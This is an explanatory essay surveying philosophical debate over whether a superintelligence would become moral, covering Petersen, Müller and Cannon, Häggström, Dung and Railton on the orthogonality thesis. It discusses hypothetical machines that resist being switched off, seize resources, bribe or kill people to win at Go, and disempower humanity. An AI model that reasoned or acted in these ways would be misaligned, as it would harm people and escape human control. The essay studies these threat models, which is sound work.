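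Petersen adds an argument about the machine's predecessors. A paperclip maximizer designs its successors to pursue its own goal, and it can see that its predecessors, including the people who designed it, built it to pursue theirs. Petersen thinks that learning what they wanted is at least highly relevant to learning its own goal, and may be the same thing. He argues that the machine can work out why people would or wouldn't want more paperclips, so it will settle on making useful ones.

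The backward step is harder to justify than the forward one. A machine has a reason to make its successors share its goal, because they will then help to achieve it. Adopting its predecessors' goals has no such benefit, unless its goal was already to do what they wanted. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, and people who understand this still use contraception without thinking that they have misunderstood their own aims. Petersen wrote in 2020 that reproduction is only the goal that nature "imperfectly designed us to achieve", and not our one true final goal. Evolution has no intentions, so the parallel is loose, but a child whose parents had her so that she would take over the farm may also fully understand their plan and still prefer to be a dentist. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* similarly argues that a superintelligence might be excellent at writing ethics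 papers and not care what it ought to do.

Petersen's partial answer is that his machine is still learning what its goal is. Unlike the farmer's daughter, who has her own wishes to weigh against her parents' plan, a machine without a settled goal has nothing to weigh against its makers' intentions. Those intentions are also good evidence of what the instructions in its program were supposed to mean. But they determine the machine's goal only if its standard for a correct goal is what its makers meant, and the designers would have to build that standard into the ν in the formula.

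Makers can also want terrible things. Petersen imagines a mad scientist who plans to turn everything and everyone into paperclips. He replies that the scientist is a successor too, and that the machine will find no sharp line between her goals and those of other humans, so it will have to make everyone's conflicting goals cohere. He compares this to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should do roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.

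However, two things can differ greatly without a sharp line between them, as noon and midnight do, and the scientist's plan is still very different from her neighbours' wish to stay alive. Coherence also doesn't determine how much each person's goals should count. A machine could remove the conflict between the scientist and everyone else by discarding either her goal or theirs. To choose as an ethical person would, it already needs some principle about whose goals matter and how much.

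### Simple goals and the 30% estimate

Petersen concedes that his argument does not cover a goal so simple that the machine doesn't need to learn it. For example, engineers might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size to fixed tolerances and have the machine maximize the number of such paperclips. He is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a goal. He suggests that the content of a goal may depend partly on the possible means to it, and a superintelligence would have an enormous range of means. But he admits that this might be wrong, in which case "we would still be in serious trouble".

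The exception may be large. Dung points out that developers can train even large models capable of very sophisticated processing to maximize something as simple as a video game score. Some of these systems collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing properly. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce a superintelligence's wide range of abilities.

Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He thought each of his claims was plausible, but the argument needs all of them to be true, which is much less likely. He gave no figures for the separate steps, but if seven independent premises each had an 84% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be about 30%. He said he would have given a higher estimate before he read Bostrom's book, and he supposed that Bostrom's estimate would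 be much lower.

Petersen thought even a 30% chance was enough to affect how people spend their money. Donors were giving money to AI safety that would otherwise have gone to saving people from starvation, and too much caution could delay a friendly superintelligence that might end famine. He still recommended being very careful. The chance of disaster is lower than the remaining 70%, though, because designers might make a superintelligence ethical on purpose.

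### What Petersen kept and changed

By 2020 Petersen assumed that the danger from superintelligence was real. He wrote in *Machines learning values* that he had been sceptical when he started reading the literature, but that it had scared him. He described his earlier paper as the best comfort he could find in reply to Bostrom, and called that comfort "pretty cold". He no longer argued that a superintelligence would become ethical by itself, and instead discussed how people might build one that learns values like theirs.

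In 2020 Petersen kept Hume's dilemma, specificationism and coherence reasoning, but gave coherence a different role. In 2017 he had considered it too formal to count as a goal. Now he allowed that maximal coherence could be the agent's true final goal, a fixed "umpire" between its beliefs and desires that it can never learn or revise. This brings him closer to Bostrom's view that something stays fixed while the agent learns. He added that no agent could pursue coherence alone, because it must start with some desires to make coherent, such as a desire for food or for images of paperclips. If it starts with bad ones, it may end up like Gibbard's Caligula. The 2020 paper does not repeat the appeal to predecessors, and it leaves the designers to supply the friendly content.

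Petersen suggests that designers could get a machine to learn its goal by giving it many simple values and rules for balancing them. A machine rewarded only for seeing smiles might fill space with tiny smiling faces, a danger Yudkowsky had described. But if it is also rewarded for laughter, contented sighs, certain brain scans and the absence of coercion, it may suspect that one thing, happiness, lies behind most of these signs, and try to find out what happiness is.

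The result would depend heavily on the balancing rules. Petersen's example is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Petersen invented the scores used here.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

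Harvard is the better choice if research has the greatest weight, and Columbia is if culture does. Designers of a superintelligence would likewise have to find the right simple values and the right mixture of them, which Petersen calls the recipe problem. A cook can improve a recipe by trial and error, but the designers would probably not get a chance to correct their first mistake.

Part of Petersen's hopeful view from 2017 still holds. He thought designers could give a machine basic aversions and attractions that match people's judgements about particular cases, and leave it to find the principles that best unify them. For instance, it might begin with an aversion to all violence and conclude that broader principles justify some violent acts. A superintelligence would be very good at this, and might reach a system of values that people would recognize as more coherent than their own.

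His later public statements have been gloomier. In *Time for a timeout on ‘horrors’ of A(lien) I(ntelligence)*, Petersen (2023) explained why he had signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on developing the most powerful AI. He described an earlier academic reply to Bostrom, evidently the 2017 paper, as a stage of "denial", and said that Bostrom had already considered and refuted his objections, though he didn't say which ones. He kept working on the problem of learning values, and his curriculum vitae lists a 2024 talk called "Learning your one true utility". In February 2026 he spoke in Buffalo on whether AI is an existential threat, and according to Nickel City Forum's *Forum 2/26/26* (2026), his answer is yes.

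## Müller and Cannon's argument that general intelligence can question its goals

Petersen's argument covers only a machine that still has to learn what its goal is. Müller and Cannon considered a machine that starts with a definite goal, such as winning at Go. If it is clever enough to threaten humanity, they argued, it should also be clever enough to ask whether winning at Go matters. They were attacking one argument for existential risk, and did not try to show that a superintelligence would become moral.

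### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon attack an argument that combines the orthogonality thesis with what they call the "singularity claim", that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think both premises are true on suitable readings, but they object that these readings give "intelligence" two different meanings, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The same error occurs in the argument that no feather is dark because feathers are light and nothing light is dark.

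The singularity claim relies on Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, which Müller and Cannon take to mean a greater degree of human-like intelligence. They call this general intelligence, and it includes the ability to question one's own goals. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to ends. General intelligence presumably includes that skill, but then the thesis would cover only part of a superintelligence's mind, and the superintelligence might still use the rest to question its goal.

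The argument would be valid if "intelligence" meant the same thing in both premises, so Müller and Cannon tried each meaning in turn. They found that either meaning makes one premise doubtful.

| Meaning of "intelligence" in both premises | Singularity claim | Orthogonality thesis |
|---|---|---|
| General | True | Doubtful |
| Instrumental | Doubtful | True |

If "intelligence" means general intelligence, the difficulty is that people reflect on their goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was worthwhile and stop. We hold people responsible for their actions partly because they can respond to reasons, including moral ones, and a machine that far exceeds human abilities should be able to respond to them too.

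This shows that a superintelligence could revise its goals, which hardly anyone denies. Müller and Cannon think it also counts against orthogonality, because they take that thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom's thesis is weaker than that. It is consistent with a machine that regularly reflects on its goal of making paperclips and always keeps that goal.

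### The foot soldier and the general

If "intelligence" has its instrumental meaning, it is hard to explain how the machine becomes dangerous. Müller and Cannon point out that AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any human, threatens nobody. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. Omohundro had imagined one that calculates that it would play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and tries to get both. To do that, it would have to consider the world beyond the board.

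Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with the general of his army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general must keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a dangerous machine would have to resemble the general, and they see no reason why a machine that can rethink its problem this broadly would stop short of questioning its own goal.

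But the general in their example never questions the war. She gives up the battle because losing it helps her win the war, which is ordinary instrumental reasoning. A general who asked whether her country should be fighting at all would be reflecting on something closer to a final goal, and she could be very good at winning wars without ever asking that question.

Häggström therefore denies that the argument needs two kinds of intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he reads both premises as being about instrumental intelligence. The singularity claim may not even need superintelligence, since, as the philosopher Dung notes in a 2024 reply to Müller and Cannon, an AI might overpower humanity if it were better than people in a few strategically important domains.

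### The Go player's thoughts

To show how arbitrary the usual picture is, Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a massively improved Go program that would do anything to win. On that picture, the program can work out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it can't think, for example, that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go.

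Häggström replies that "accessible" is ambiguous. A thought is weakly accessible to an agent that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible to one that can also conclude that it is true. People can consider all the moral thoughts on the list, so a superintelligence can too. It doesn't follow that all of them are strongly accessible to it, because greater intelligence also helps an agent avoid false beliefs. A superintelligence can easily consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely than a fool to accept it.

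He thinks the Go player would reject the moral thoughts for the same reason. If "better" means "leading to more wins", keeping a promise isn't better when it doesn't affect the number of wins. This depends on the machine using "better" in that sense. If the word has a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's goals, the machine might accept that keeping promises is better, and the dispute would then be about whether accepting this changes what the machine does.

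One critic online illustrated the machine's point of view by imagining a person in a simulation full of unconscious characters. Everyone this person loves is in a real prison and will be tortured forever unless White wins a certain game of Go. The person would bribe the characters or get rid of them, and playing honourably would seem irrelevant. A Go-playing machine could treat real people the same way without any false beliefs about them, because it didn't care about them.

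Häggström regards the human habit of revising goals as a sign of confusion, because he thinks people lack a clear view of their final goals, if they have any, and try different ways of living until one suits them. He compares the single-minded machine to a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. The comparison is awkward for him because many addicts wish they did not want the drug.

### Four ways reflection might change nothing

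Müller and Cannon list four ways in which an intelligent agent might go on pursuing a bad goal. They reject all four, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström answers each separately.

| What might happen | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| The agent is unable to reflect on its goals | Impossible, because a superintelligence can by definition do what people can |
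| It is able to reflect but does not | It would sometimes reflect, though it is unclear how often |
| It reflects but never revises its goals | Nearly right: it would revise them rarely or never, except in special dealings with other agents |
| It revises its goals but does not act on them | Impossible, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts towards achieving |

Häggström is least certain about how often a superintelligence would reflect, and thinks the answer may depend on the machine's design. People seem to step back and consider their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more, but he calls this a wild extrapolation. Reflection would also be little help if it came late. The same online critic imagined a machine that destroys all life, fills the galaxies with computers to study Go, and concludes 30 million years later that Go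 doesn't matter.

His answer to the last possibility is true by definition, but it does not cover a machine that concludes another goal would be better and still does not adopt it.

The case against revision is the usual argument for goal-content integrity. When the paperclip maximizer asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it still judges the answer by how many paperclips would result.

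The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look past paperclips, see that ecosystems matter more by some more fundamental measure, and change its goal. Häggström answered that if a machine did this, its final goal had never been making paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal.

Häggström later admitted that this reply has "a bit of circularity to it". It assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of the theory he was defending. If every sufficiently intelligent agent would give up paperclips once it understood morality, no superintelligence could have such a goal. The reply also makes it hard to describe any change of heart, because by the same reasoning a miser who becomes generous was never a miser and only wanted money until he found something better.

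### Answers to critics online

Müller and Cannon ended their paper by admitting that they could well be wrong somewhere. Discussing it online, they said they were not claiming that AI poses no existential risk, only that they had looked for a sound version of the standard argument and failed to find one. When a critic pointed out that many people who worry about AI think it *could* escape human control, not that it *would*, they agreed that the argument might not need the stronger claim and would then take a different form.

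Another critic asked why a purely instrumental intelligence couldn't improve itself and seize the resources it needed. Müller and Cannon answered that such an intelligence would be very limited. Generality comes in degrees, and they thought any degree high enough to threaten humanity would also rule out orthogonality. But seizing resources takes knowledge of engineering, people and strategy, all of which would help the machine reach its present goal. Müller and Cannon did not explain why a machine with this knowledge would also have to drop that goal.

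Someone else offered AIXI, the ideal agent from which Armstrong's argument starts, as an example of a superintelligence whose goal never changes. Müller and Cannon replied that their paper had already dealt with AIXI, which cannot revise its reward function. This is a fair answer to the claim that AIXI reflects on its goal and keeps it. But AIXI would be extremely powerful without reflecting on its goal, so it still counts against the idea that great power requires such reflection.

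Critics also asked why reflection should lead to better goals. In the paper's example, an adult playing chess with a child may decide to let the child win so that both enjoy the game, but another adult might play to win so that the child learns that the world is hard. Müller and Cannon replied that they assumed only that the results of reflection would not be random. One commenter objected that non-random reflection might still lead machines to conclude that humans were evil beings who had enslaved them.

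Müller and Cannon had no theory of how goals relate to one another. Their most important concession was that an agent might need a goal it cannot change in order to judge anything at all, including its other goals. If it does, reflection can change only the goals that this one leaves open, much as Petersen's machine can revise its other desires but not its fixed aim of coherence.

### Would moral knowledge change the goal?

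Müller and Cannon considered two further assumptions that might save the argument for existential risk. One is relativism, on which every goal is as good as any other, so reflection can't show that one is better. They thought that people who warn about AI could then call extinction a risk only by their own ethics, and could not discuss with anyone else whether it was bad. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that objective moral truths exist, yet discusses ethical positions almost daily.

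The other assumption is that a machine might know what is right and not be moved by it. Müller and Cannon replied that this assumption would need a separate defence, would make orthogonality unnecessary, and might leave the machine with no motivation at all. But a machine that lacks moral motivation can still be motivated to make paperclips, and if it is also highly intelligent, it is the kind of agent that is possible under the orthogonality thesis.

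Knowledge of ordinary facts doesn't seem to be enough to move such a machine. Häggström supposes that the Go player knows that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. It could accept either statement and carry on, because it cares about Go. He thinks the most promising hope is that some moral truths are objective and compelling. For that to work, three views must all be correct:

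1. Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
2. Knowability: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Moral internalism: an agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He uses "cognitivism" for the view that moral truths are knowable, although philosophers normally use it for the view that moral judgements can be true or false. His internalism is also unusually strong. Internalism is more commonly defined as the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated, or has a reason, to do it, though other motives might outweigh that.

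Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35% of metaethicists, who study what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. In the same group, 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism, the view that a person can sincerely judge an act to be right without any motivation to do it. The survey did not ask about knowability, but Dung says few philosophers now deny it.

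If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% of metaethicists would favour both (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the actual share is probably lower. These percentages measure opinion, not the probability that the views are true.

### Dung's two replies

According to Dung, people who expect an intelligent machine to be good confuse moral ability with moral motivation. Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is independent of motives, but not necessarily of moral ability.

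People often revise their goals, so they are an obvious counterexample to the view that intelligent agents keep their final goals. Dung replies that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reasoning does not remove. This is not quite convincing, because a hunger striker can decide that a cause matters more than eating, even while still hungry. Dung also replies that AI systems may differ from people, because training may fix a machine's final goal through a process separate from its reasoning.

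Dung also accepts a strong form of internalism for the sake of argument, but says that it doesn't predict how a machine will behave, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Most internalists accept that there could be an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. They say that when she calls lying wrong, she is not sincerely judging that it is wrong, perhaps because she only means that other people call it wrong.

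If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, internalism implies only that it was not making a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

Even if, as a realist could answer, such a machine lacks moral knowledge and so is not fully superintelligent, it could still kill everyone. To make internalism reassuring, the realist must show that becoming very intelligent would cause a machine to make genuine moral judgements, but Dung thinks that what amoralists lack is unrelated to intelligence.

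Weaker forms of internalism give even less protection, because on some versions moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) separates moral intentions from moral feelings, since a person can feel compassion for the homeless without planning to help, and an AI could intend to act morally without feeling compassion. A machine could therefore have moral intentions even if internalism is false, but they would have to come from something other than its moral knowledge.

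### Realist arguments and moral learning

A post called *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues directly for the causal link. Intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, including true moral beliefs if there are moral truths. Believing that something is wrong is a strong reason not to do it, so a superintelligence will probably have moral goals. The post concedes that strong externalism would block this argument. It also does not apply the argument to the weak thesis that a paperclip maximizer exists somewhere among all possible machines.

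As one commenter objected, the argument's steps describe tendencies, which other influences could outweigh. A machine might also be able to disempower humanity long before it was intelligent enough to find the moral truths. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more cautious, and says that if moral truths are real as mathematical truths are, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values. It adds that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. The comparison with mathematics supports the view that a machine could discover moral truths, but not that it would adopt them as goals, because knowing a mathematical truth, such as that 17 is prime, doesn't give anyone a goal.

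The philosopher Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggested a closer connection between intelligence and ethics. There may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm. If so, removing a machine's ethical sensitivity might seriously damage its general ability to solve problems, whereas engineers could remove ethics without loss if they had added it to a finished intelligence as a separate part.

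Part of his evidence comes from psychopaths, who often have poor attention and impulse control and fail to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves. He also notes that infants can work out other people's goals from their behaviour by nine months, and that children of three or four question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or causes harm. Learning about the world and learning about other people seem to develop together.

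Railton acknowledges that "Machiavellian" people can be intelligent and successful. They do well by exploiting a community that shares knowledge, but he doubts they could build one. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each used its data to gain an advantage over the others.

This is some reason to expect intelligent machines to cooperate, though not necessarily with people. A group of machines could share everything they learned with one another and still treat humans as an obstacle. Understanding people is also different from caring about them. A con artist can model other people's internal states but may not give intrinsic weight to their goals, and Railton himself says an artificial system would need to do both.

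*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic", because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. If the two developed together in animals, paperclip maximizers would be less likely to evolve. But engineers might still be able to build one, and Bostrom's thesis requires only that this be possible.

Dung says that to refute orthogonality, someone would have to show that an agent can't have, or can't learn, certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals. Training on simple rewards such as video game scores has not revealed such a link, but it might still exist for the broad abilities of a superintelligence, which perhaps only some rewards could produce. Those abilities would then limit the possible goals, but the remaining goals might be curiosity or the pursuit of power rather than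 kindness. Dung adds that his evidence may not extend to systems trained in other ways, since it is harder to say what their final goals would be.

### Morality might not favour human survival

Even a superintelligence that found the moral truth and acted on it might not spare humanity. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate this view, and they note that extinction need not harm anyone. They think nobody who warns about AI would accept such a conclusion while regretting it as a human being.

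Häggström points out that Bostrom came close to doing so in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom considered what would follow if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that agents should produce as much pleasure as possible. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to turn matter into "hedonium", the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are a very inefficient source of pleasure, so it would use their matter too.

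Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, would become hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. People could arrange this only if they could still choose the machine's goals. If moral knowledge compelled every superintelligence to maximize pleasure, any superintelligence they built would convert the Milky Way too.
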